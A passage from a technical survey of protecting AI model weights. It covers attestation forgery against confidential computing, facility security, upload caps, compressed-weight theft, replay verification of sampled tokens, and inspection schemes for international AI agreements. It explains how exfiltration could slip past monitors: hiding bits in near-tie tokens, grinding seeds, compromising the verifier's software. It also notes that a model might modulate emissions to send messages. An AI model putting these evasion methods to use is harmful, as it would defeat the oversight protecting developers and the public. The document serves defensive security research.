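"Partial" secrecy protects against an attacker who sees the encrypted data only once, for example by taking the memory modules out of a server that has just lost power, but not against one who watches the data change. Intel (2025) says the integrity mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode offers little protection against TEE.fail, which records the data without altering it.

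Programmers can make repeated values look different by mixing in fresh random data at every write. Mixing it in only once just makes the dictionary larger. The method takes extra storage, so it suits a few important keys better than a whole model. Intel has said that a microcode update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so a full repair needs new hardware.

### How a forged quote defeats GPU attestation

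A GPU's attestation report doesn't show which virtual machine is using the GPU. The remote party relies on the virtual machine's software to pass on the report from the GPU it is using, and on the processor's quote to show that this software is the approved version.

An attacker who can forge the quote can break that link. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if the GPU were in their own. The random number in the report didn't prevent this, because it shows only that the report is new, not where the GPU is.

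The team tested the method on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX. Two applications, a coding notebook and a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no hardware protection. A user who carefully checked the evidence would have believed the operator couldn't read their prompts.

A laboratory could lose its weights in the same way. If its key broker accepts any genuine Intel processor and Nvidia GPU with the right software measurements, a forged quote and a borrowed GPU report would pass its checks. The broker would then send the decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything. The attacker wouldn't have to touch the laboratory's own servers or open a GPU.

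### How far one stolen key reaches

Attestation lets people trust a machine they have never seen because they trust the company that made its processor. A key stolen from one processor therefore threatens everyone who accepts attestations from any of that maker's processors.

Compromising one machine does more damage when machines share secrets. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, gives all its validating computers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's secrets. An AI company that gives every inference server the same key to its weights takes a similar risk.

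*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from, so every quote forged with a stolen key carries that processor's identity. A laboratory that accepts only processors on its own list will reject the forgery unless the key came from one of them. Intel can also revoke a stolen key, but someone has to discover the theft first, and a server keeps working normally after its key is copied.

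### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim their products protect against these attacks. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had described this limit. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

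Months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argued that users of confidential virtual machines have to trust the site where the server is located, and that attestation provides no information about that site.

The reply is reasonable for a laboratory that trusts whoever runs the building. Confidential computing still protects its jobs from a remote intruder with root, and from administrators who never enter the server room. Guards and locks can reduce much of the remaining physical risk. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that installing a device there would involve so many people that it would risk leaving traces or being reported. The remaining weakness is an insider with a legitimate reason to open servers, such as a technician who replaces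 faulty memory.

The reply is weak if the operator is the suspect, because the operator owns the servers, controls their operating systems and decides who enters the building. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is wrong as a description of the makers' technical documents, but it seems a fair account of what many customers thought they were buying. Nvidia also promises to keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary of Confidential Bare Metal, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of physical attacks if that product relies on the same memory encryption.

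The Ritual essay quotes a more modest view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, and that the technology is useful because it makes it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. The experiments fit this view better than the promise that the host need not be trusted, since they show that an owner can carry out physical attacks cheaply but give little evidence of how easily an outsider could do so in a guarded building.

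### Proving who holds the machine

The main changes in 2026 were to attestation services. In September, Sakurai thought it unrealistic to wait for stronger memory encryption and focused on showing which organisation has the machine.

Ordinary attestation can't show whether a server is in the cloud provider's data centre. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual essay notes that anyone could run it on a TDX server at home and get a quote that looks as if it came from Google. In the first half of 2026, Google did not sign any statement that would let customers tell the two apart for an ordinary confidential virtual machine. Microsoft did, but its system made the software harder for customers to check.

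Intel's solution is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The owner of a server signs a statement that it owns the machine with a particular identifier, and a verifier compares this identifier with the one in the quote. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format for these statements. According to Sakurai, Intel was shipping POE with its attestation software by September 2026.

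POE covers only Intel's processors. AMD has an older scheme, mainly for cloud companies, that can give a registered company its own key for signing reports. Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation sign identifiers for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Its extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The Arm version ran only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

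An alliance called Proof of Cloud has people witness that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. This doesn't rely on the provider's word, but it is slow because someone has to verify every processor. Many blockchain projects chose the simpler remedy of restricting who could run their servers. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already did this or started to.

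These schemes would stop an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in Google's data centre. They can't stop Google, or a Google technician, from attaching a device to a machine that Google has truthfully endorsed. Sakurai excludes such attackers and leaves physical security to the organisation.

An endorsement can also go out of date. Intel's tool makes POE statements valid for five years by default, and the draft format has no built-in way to revoke one. If an owner sells a server in its second year, the buyer could have a machine that still appears to be in the original building. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list, which helps if verifiers check it.

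### Facility rules and shielding in the SL5 draft

These endorsements are only as reliable as the physical security of the owner's building, so the SL5 draft specifies the building in detail. Thiergart and colleagues base their rules on US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from following someone in. Visiting engineers need a continuous escort, and staff log everything the engineers do.

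Together with the rule that staff work in pairs, this makes it much harder for one dishonest technician to attach a device. It doesn't stop two who cooperate, or one whose colleague doesn't recognise the device.

The draft also requires motion sensors and a response to alarms within 5 minutes where protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved containers. The TEE.fail attack reportedly takes about 15 minutes, so the slower response leaves little margin, although an intruder would also need time to open the container and gain control of the host.

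Servers that handle the most important models must stand in shielded racks that reduce the power of radio signals ten-billion-fold (100 decibels). The shielding is meant to prevent a different physical attack, in which someone outside picks up the equipment's electromagnetic emissions. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary these emissions to send messages. The racks offer no particular protection against someone who is allowed to open them.

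### Tamper detection and checks on delivery

The draft's tamper protection covers the AI chips, where data is unencrypted during calculations. It would not protect the host's memory modules, which all three attacks targeted. The draft addresses these attacks indirectly by requiring chips that protect the model without relying on the host, so that stealing the host's keys would no longer expose the model. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs don't meet that requirement.

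Operators can add simpler measures to existing servers, such as numbered seals. A seal shows that someone has opened the case, but only if someone else inspects the seal. Many servers also have a switch that detects an open case, but it commonly reports through the BMC, and an attacker who controls the BMC could hide the alert.

Seals don't protect against an attacker who had access to the machine before they were applied. In the Intel support forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod raised the possibility that someone could extract a key from a processor months before its installation, for instance before selling the processor second-hand, and use the key later. An inspector would find nothing, because the attacker would have removed the device used to extract the key and left the processor unchanged.

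A factory reset is a partial remedy. It gives an Intel server a new identifier for POE, so quotes forged with the old key won't match a statement the owner signs after the reset. TEE Anchor uses a different identifier, and Sakurai lists resettable identifiers as future work, so TEE Anchor may not distinguish a key stolen before delivery from the server's new key.

A reset can't remove altered hardware, so the draft calls for physical inspection, checks for counterfeits and checks on where components came from. Laboratories must also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

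Testing a random sample of chips is much more likely to detect widespread tampering than a targeted attack on a few chips. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 chips and tests 200 at random. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only one, the chance is 2%. An altered chip could also behave normally during the tests, in which case the laboratory would accept it even if it tested all 10,000.

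## Limits and checks outside the compromised machine

Suppose an attacker controls everything on an inference server, including the framework, operating system and firmware, and can forge its attestations. If the company that runs the server is honest and still controls its other machines, it can use them to limit how much data leaves the server and to check whether the server's answers are the ones the model would have given.

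### Weight enclaves and bandwidth caps

Most valuable secrets are small files, but current models can have trillions of weights, which take up terabytes (*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a 2024 post). An attacker who can't enter the building has to send all of that over the network. If the network can carry only 50 gigabytes out of the data centre, the attacker can't steal more than that, whatever software they control.

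The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system that needs direct access to the most valuable models inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the laboratory's network within a single building. Training, fine-tuning and inference for these models all happen there. Work that doesn't need their weights, such as running less sensitive models, happens elsewhere on the network. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate at which data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The cap should work even if nobody notices the attack. The draft doesn't specify a cap, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attacker the laboratory expects.

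A device that only counts outgoing data and blocks it at a limit can be very simple, which makes it easier to trust than a server. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre so that several separately built monitors can measure the same traffic. The monitors would have no internet connection, and staff would read them on a screen. The post also suggests using an outgoing cable that physically cannot carry the model's weights quickly, in case every monitor fails. The timing of messages can also leak information. The post's author thinks the company could keep this leak very small, but perhaps only if the computers operating the cable are uncompromised.

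Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its model weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

### How long a theft takes

The time an attacker needs, in days, is

T = S / (B × f),

where S is the size of the weights, B is the amount of data that may leave per day, and f is the fraction of it that the attacker can use unnoticed.

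Suppose the weights are 1 terabyte and the service sends out 1 terabyte a day. If the attacker can use all of the outflow, f is 1 and the theft takes one day. If the attacker can use only 0.5% of it, f is 0.005 and the theft takes 200 days. Capping the outflow at 5 gigabytes a day would also make the theft take 200 days, even if the attacker could use every byte.

A theft that takes an hour may be over before anyone can respond. If it takes 200 days, the security team has many chances to find the intruder, and the company may have replaced the model with a better one by the end.

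The attacker can also shrink S by compressing the model. Companies that compress a model for everyday use need it to keep running well, but a thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about fourteenfold, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used, and it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. Compression on this scale would cut the 200 days to about two weeks.

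The paper also suggests that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, but the evidence is weaker. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test at about 1.5 bits per weight, although the model received only a twentieth as much repair training. The most extreme figure, 160-fold for a model with 70 billion weights, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. The researchers did not fully test that model's answers.

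Brown and colleagues also estimated how fast a thief could hide data in the answers of a public AI service. They assumed up to 200,000 fake accounts, with a tenth of each answer carrying stolen data. For a model of 3.6 terabytes, their assumptions give these times:

| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
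| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The assumptions favour the attacker, but comparing the rows is still useful. Adding voice and video speeds up the theft far more than compression does. The researchers suggest keeping the language model on different servers from the programs that generate images and sound. The company can then cap the rate at which data leaves the language model's servers, which only need to send text.

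A slower theft is also more likely to be caught. If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 6,000 days has about a 0.25% chance of succeeding, compared with 83% for one who needs 188 days.

Changing the weights before they reach the server helps less. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, the compressed version grew by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the company made that copy. The mark survived brief further training, so it could help investigators trace a leak. However, they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

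### Sending fewer bits to users

A company can set a lower cap if its service needs to send less data. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. A capable model could also send only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

The company can also compress the answers. In Redwood Research's scheme, the protected servers and the machines outside both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company can tolerate. A token to which the weaker model gives probability p takes about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits to send. A token with a probability of 99% takes about 0.01 bits and one with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6 bits, so only tokens with a low probability use much of the cap.

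The post's guess was that this might compress text 100-fold. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports less compression. Small models adapted to the topic of a conversation compressed answers about tenfold. Asking the large model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems more briefly increased the compression to between 25- and 30-fold.

The same paper tested a much stricter limit. A small model outside the protected area drafted an answer and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model answered each with one bit. Among problems that only stronger models had originally solved, the small model solved 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But it often did about as well when it answered its own questions. On algebra problems, for example, it solved 28.6% by itself and 27.5% with the large model's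 help. The large model also had the correct answer available when it replied, so the results are weak evidence that ten bits can substitute for a capable model.

The draft's cap assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the laboratory needs to send. This is most plausible for a very large model used mainly inside the company. It is less plausible for a small, cheap model that serves millions of people, because its answers may add up to many times the size of its weights. In early 2024, the Redwood Research post estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

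### The cost for distributed training

Caps on data transfer are much harder to use when training is spread over several data centres. The sites must exchange model updates, and a full update contains one number for every weight, so a connection fast enough for ordinary distributed training is also fast enough to steal the model.

The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves. Any transfer above the cap must go on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried under guard. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, far more often than a courier could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day. They accept that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule, in which case a laboratory would have to fit each run into one building.

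The less sensitive parts of the network may connect over long distances, but only through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether this would withstand an attack by a state. If so, the rule on physical media might be relaxed for enclaves, but the company would still have to stop a compromised server from sending the weights through the encrypted link.

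### How a fixed seed makes an answer checkable

A cap limits B, but the attacker can still use whatever output it allows. They can hide data in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography, for instance by writing "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The 2024 post proposed a filter that flags text to which a reference model assigns unusually low probability. An attacker can get past such a filter by choosing only between words that read naturally in context.

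Replay verification checks each choice of word. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%. The software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "big" if it is below 0.6 and "large" otherwise. A fixed formula produces all the random numbers for an answer from a starting value called a seed. If the seed produces 0.37, an honest server has to write "big".

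Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues built a check on this in November 2025:

1. A gateway outside the inference server records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample and works out which tokens an honest server would have written.
3. The security team investigates if the answers differ too much from the expected ones.

The verification server runs the model on the prompt and the finished answer together, and computes the probabilities for every position in one pass. This typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the answer again. It also prevents one harmless difference from changing everything after it, because the server checks each token against the text the user received.

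The verifier's sample of messages can be small. A service that sends 1 terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages sends 500 million of them. If 1% carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of these, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. But the verifier may not recognise a malicious message even if it is in the sample.

### Why harmless differences blur the check

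Two uncompromised servers can produce different outputs because GPUs don't always round in the same way, for instance when one server is handling more requests than the other. Suppose the seed produces 0.59999. The verifier puts the boundary between "big" and "large" at 0.6 and selects "big", but rounding on the inference server moves the boundary to 0.59998, so that server selects "large".

Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to measure how much its output varied. At about 95% of points, every answer that had reached that point continued with the same token. At most of the others, the answers split between two tokens. A Llama model run on the researchers' own equipment was more consistent, with a single continuation at 99.8% of points.

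An attacker can hide data in these near-ties. To limit how much, the verifier works out which tokens rounding could plausibly have produced at each position t. Call this set A<sub>t</sub>. An attacker who stays within the sets can send at most

Σ<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub> |A<sub>t</sub>|

bits in an answer. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries at most one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry at most 20 bits. It could carry about 16,000 if the attacker were free to choose any token.

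This bound covers every way of hiding data in the choice of tokens, including methods not yet invented. But the size of the sets depends on the prompt, so an attacker with fake accounts can look for prompts that produce many near-ties. The researchers do not settle how much this would help.

The tests used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. Each model answered 500 prompts from real users in up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what a free choice of tokens could carry. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model proposes tokens for the large one to check.

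The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. Its abstract gives a rate below 10<sup>-2</sup>, or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10<sup>-2</sup>%, or one honest token in 10,000. The second figure is probably right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent. With answers of 500 tokens, a rate of one token in 10,000 would flag about 5% of honest answers, while a rate of 1% would flag nearly all of them.

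The paper's example of a theft slowed from 1 day to more than 200 days has a similar problem. It describes a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic per day. If "Gb" means gigabits, the daily traffic is 125 gigabytes, and the theft would take 8 days without the check and 1,600 days with it. The stated times are correct only if the traffic is 1 terabyte per day, the figure the paper uses elsewhere.

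The 200-fold slowdown is also relative to an attacker who can fill every answer with arbitrary tokens, which users would notice immediately. Brown and colleagues assumed a careful attacker who can use only a tenth of the outflow. Replay verification would slow that attacker by a factor of roughly 20.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient attacker can leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a way to combine the evidence from many answers without raising many false alarms.

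The method also measures how close each mismatch was to a tie, because rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but rarely reverses a clear win. Only counting the answers that contain a mismatch would not work well, since between 41% and 87% of honest answers in the tests contained at least one. During a period when the company trusts the server, the verifier measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch wider than each of seven thresholds.

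For each threshold, the verifier then keeps a running score that starts at 1. After every answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contained a mismatch that wide and 0 if it did not, q is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If q is 10%, the largest λ allowed is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For an honest server that triggers the test 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A server that triggers it more often can push the score up quickly.

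The verifier raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A standard theorem limits an honest server's chance of reaching that level to 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurements brings the maximum false-alarm risk to 1%.

The researchers first tested an attacker who didn't know the seed and so couldn't tell which choices would look like near-ties. The method caught this attacker in every simulated run on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It did much less well against an attacker who knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties:

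| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Highest leak tested, in bits per token | Runs in which the method caught that leak within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They produced more harmless mismatches, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design caused this.

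Even the undetected leak is slow. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it carried about 0.2% of the data that freely chosen tokens could. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a daily outflow of 1 terabyte would take around 500 days, or a little over a month if the thief first compressed the model fourteenfold.

Small secrets are much harder to protect with bandwidth caps. At the same rate, an attacker could extract a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of average length in the test. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then needs only its key. A company that relies on bandwidth caps therefore shouldn't keep its backup keys on an inference server.

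Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested Rinberg and colleagues' token classification as a simple alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. The alarm went off in 98.4% to 100% of honest runs and missed the attacker who didn't know the seed. This was only one possible use of the method, because Rinberg and colleagues had left each company to decide how to combine the scores. The result supports the lower of their two false-alarm rates. In one comparison, the alarm did not go off in 1.6% of honest runs of about 52,000 tokens each, which would be practically impossible if the classification flagged 1 in 100 honest tokens.

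The 1% guarantee holds only while the service runs much as it did when the company took its measurements. A software update or a different mix of prompts may require new measurements. If the server was already compromised when the company measured it, the verifier will treat the attack as normal. The researchers had each server handle one request at a time, but a real service handles many at once, which is likely to cause more harmless mismatches.

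### What still has to be honest

These measures move trust from the inference server to a few other parts of the data centre:

| Part outside the server | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| The device that enforces the cap | Raise the limit |
| The gateway that keeps the records | Leave messages out, or record the honest answer after sending a different one |
| The source of the seeds | Pick seeds whose honest answers happen to carry stolen data |
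| The selection of the sample | Hide data only in messages that nobody will check |
| The verification server | Report that every answer matches, or leak its own copy of the weights |

An attacker who can try about 1,000 seeds for each answer can usually find one that makes the model produce an answer encoding ten bits of the attacker's choice. Every token will pass the check, because the model did generate the answer from that seed. A trusted machine therefore has to choose the seeds, and the server must not be able to keep requesting new ones until one suits the attacker.

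The server must not be able to control the device that enforces the cap, so a DPU network card would need Nvidia's stricter setting. The gateway should also block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a recorded request, so that an attacker inside can't send data without help from outside.

The verification server also holds the weights, so it needs its own cap. That cap can be very low, because the server only has to report its verdicts. The server can also run slowly and spend most of its time disconnected from the network.

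Replay verification detects hidden data but doesn't normally stop it from getting out, because the user receives the answer before anyone checks it. A company could hold each answer until the verifier approves it, but then it would have to check every answer and users would have to wait. If outgoing data is capped, checking a sample later may be enough, since only a small part of the model could be leaked before the check.

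### Separate software for the verifier

A verification server is of little use if it runs the same compromised software as the inference server. Suppose an attacker has altered the PyTorch build that the company installs on both. The altered build hides data in the inference server's answers, and on the verification server it can detect the checking program and report that everything matches.

A verifier with its own installation of PyTorch can still be compromised along with the server it checks if both copies come from the same package mirror or build system. The verifier also needs its own administrators and credentials, because an intruder who stole a key to both systems could change both. It should load the weights from a protected reference copy, not from the server it is checking.

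Rinberg and colleagues suggest maintaining a second set of inference software alongside the first. A cheaper option is to use a version of the company's code from before the intruder arrived, if the company knows when that was. The verifier can use simpler code than the main service because it doesn't have to be fast. It could even run on CPUs, which would remove the GPU's driver and firmware from the trusted computing base. A company could also have several verifiers, each run by a different team.

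A verifier that runs on independent software and hardware will usually round numbers differently from the machine it checks, so it has to accept more tokens as harmless. This gives an attacker more room to hide data. A company can reduce the rounding differences by using the same number formats and sampling rules on both sides while keeping the code separate, but it would still need to measure the remaining differences on its own systems. If an outside inspector also had to trust the result, the company and the inspector would need equipment they both trusted.

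### Sabotage before deployment

A verifier with clean software can detect some sabotage on the inference server as well as theft. If the server runs a different model, or a malicious compiler adds a backdoor like ImpNet's, the server's answers will differ from the expected ones. The verifier will notice only if its sample includes enough of the affected answers, which is unlikely if the attacker uses the backdoor once. The same comparison can also find accidental faults, such as the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025.

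Neither measure helps if the attacker sabotaged the model before the company deployed it. If a compromised framework planted a backdoor during training, the backdoor is part of the approved weights. A server running those weights correctly will give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears, and the verifier will calculate the same answer and report a match. A cap won't stop the harmful answer either, because it may be only a few words long. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude models whose intended behaviour includes revealing their own weights.

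An intruder can also use the model on the compromised server without stealing the weights. This may require sending out very little data. Redwood Research thinks this is probably much less bad than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. The company can end the misuse by regaining control of the server, but it can't take back a stolen copy of the weights.

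## When the data-centre operator is the party being checked

A data-centre owner lawfully has root on every server, chooses the ML framework, installs the firmware and can open any case, so it doesn't have to break into anything to run a forbidden job. The party checking it may be a regulator, a customer who paid for a particular model, or a rival government that has signed an AI treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that the political feasibility of such treaties can depend on whether states can check one another's compliance.

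Researchers call the owner the prover and the inspector the verifier. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the hardest case, in which each side is a state working with all its domestic companies. In this case, the owner wants to hide work and the inspector wants to steal the owner's weights and code, so either side may attack the checking equipment.

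### Why the owner's own records carry little weight

The owner can rewrite job logs, and the inspector can read a chip's usage counters only through hardware and firmware that the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that reliable counters would need tamper-resistant ways to read them and attested monitoring firmware, neither of which exists yet.

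An owner with physical access may be able to forge ordinary attestation. Even a genuine attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so an owner could show the inspector one approved server and run the forbidden job on another. Cankaya also doubts that states would trust commercial chip and software suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments.

Attestation is more useful where the owner has less reason or ability to cheat. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne argues that attestation could let a laboratory prove facts about a model's architecture without revealing the weights, and that customers' demand for this assurance already helps pay for the technology. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* favours confidential virtual machines in the near term because cryptographic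 proofs are very slow.

A customer can also check selected parts of a job. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides fine-tuning or inference into blocks and records hashes of the data at their boundaries. The customer recomputes chosen blocks inside a trusted execution environment and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. This could catch a provider that skips work to save money, but perhaps not one willing to physically attack that environment.

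### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into four parts. The inspector has to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that those models have the required properties, that the known data centres did no other work, and that the owner has no secret data centres. Random checks of declared records help with the first two, but they can't find a job that the owner never recorded.

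Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence:

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | What its reliability depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | The chip's design, manufacture and keys |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, to compare with the declared work | The taps and the place where analysts examine the data |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical measurements | The sensors and the facility that re-runs declared work |
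| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Whether staff can lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Each state's own agencies, whose findings others may be unable to check |

Memory checks and cryptographic proofs can support the technical layers, by testing for hidden data and confirming declared calculations.

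### Security features on the chip

A chip that recorded its own work could give the inspector the most detailed evidence. But both sides would have to trust that chip, and a manufacturer can make changes that are extremely difficult to find. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hardware backdoor by changing only the traces of other elements added to the silicon, without adding any circuits. In three decades of work on nuclear treaties, researchers have not built electronics that both sides trust, except for very simple chips.

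A proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) puts the checks in a separate processor that works with the AI chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor needs access to the chip's workload data, an accurate clock and control over how the owner uses the chip. An enclosure around the hardware could permanently disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

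According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), these processors could issue receipts showing what data a chip processed and what it did with that data. The system could combine receipts from many chips into a summary that keeps the details private. One unsolved problem is that an owner might do some of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results as supposed training data. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG with the network taps because some versions could be added to existing AI chips.

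### A device that fingerprints a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tap that doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. The tap, called the Secure Gateway Device, sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world, and all traffic into and out of the cluster has to pass through it. In the usual arrangement, it sits between the gateway that decrypts incoming internet traffic and the network that leads to the servers.

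The device handles traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites fields in the packet headers that could carry hidden messages. Where the new values must be unpredictable, both sides contribute random numbers, each committing to its own before seeing the other's.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. It hashes the packets' contents in agreed groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The owner keeps the contents.
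4. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where trusted machines re-run the work.

An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so both sides can inspect it. The owner recalculates the hashes from its own data to confirm that only hashes are leaving the building.

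The design has only been run as a Python simulation, which reached about 39 megabits per second. It is meant for links of 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times faster, and nobody has built the hardware. Speed may not be the main obstacle, since other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits per second. Nobody has tested whether the complete device can withstand attacks by both sides.

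Storage also looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

If the data match the hashes and the re-run gives the same output, the inspector has good evidence that the output came from the declared work. The device doesn't observe the computation itself, so it would miss an undeclared job whose results stayed in the building or whose useful result was only a few bits long. It would also miss data that left by another route, such as a hidden radio or the power line, so the inspector would need to guard the building too.

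The owner could also hide data in the model's answers, because replay checks like those of Rinberg and colleagues still allow about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about a kilobit a day.

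Exact replay could close most of this gap. Cankaya says the owner would need to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the server processed together. The inspector could then reproduce the rounding exactly, even on different hardware. His demonstration used a small model and was slow.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a simpler use of the network. An inspector could let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but severely limit their connection to other chips. These chips could still answer text requests but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run. The inspector would need physical access to the site but wouldn't need to see the owner's code.

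### Measuring power from outside

Every calculation uses energy, so an inspector might use an electricity meter to estimate how much work a data centre did. But the owner controls how much energy each operation needs, for example by choosing the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on the number of hidden operations, H, that the owner's energy use could conceal:

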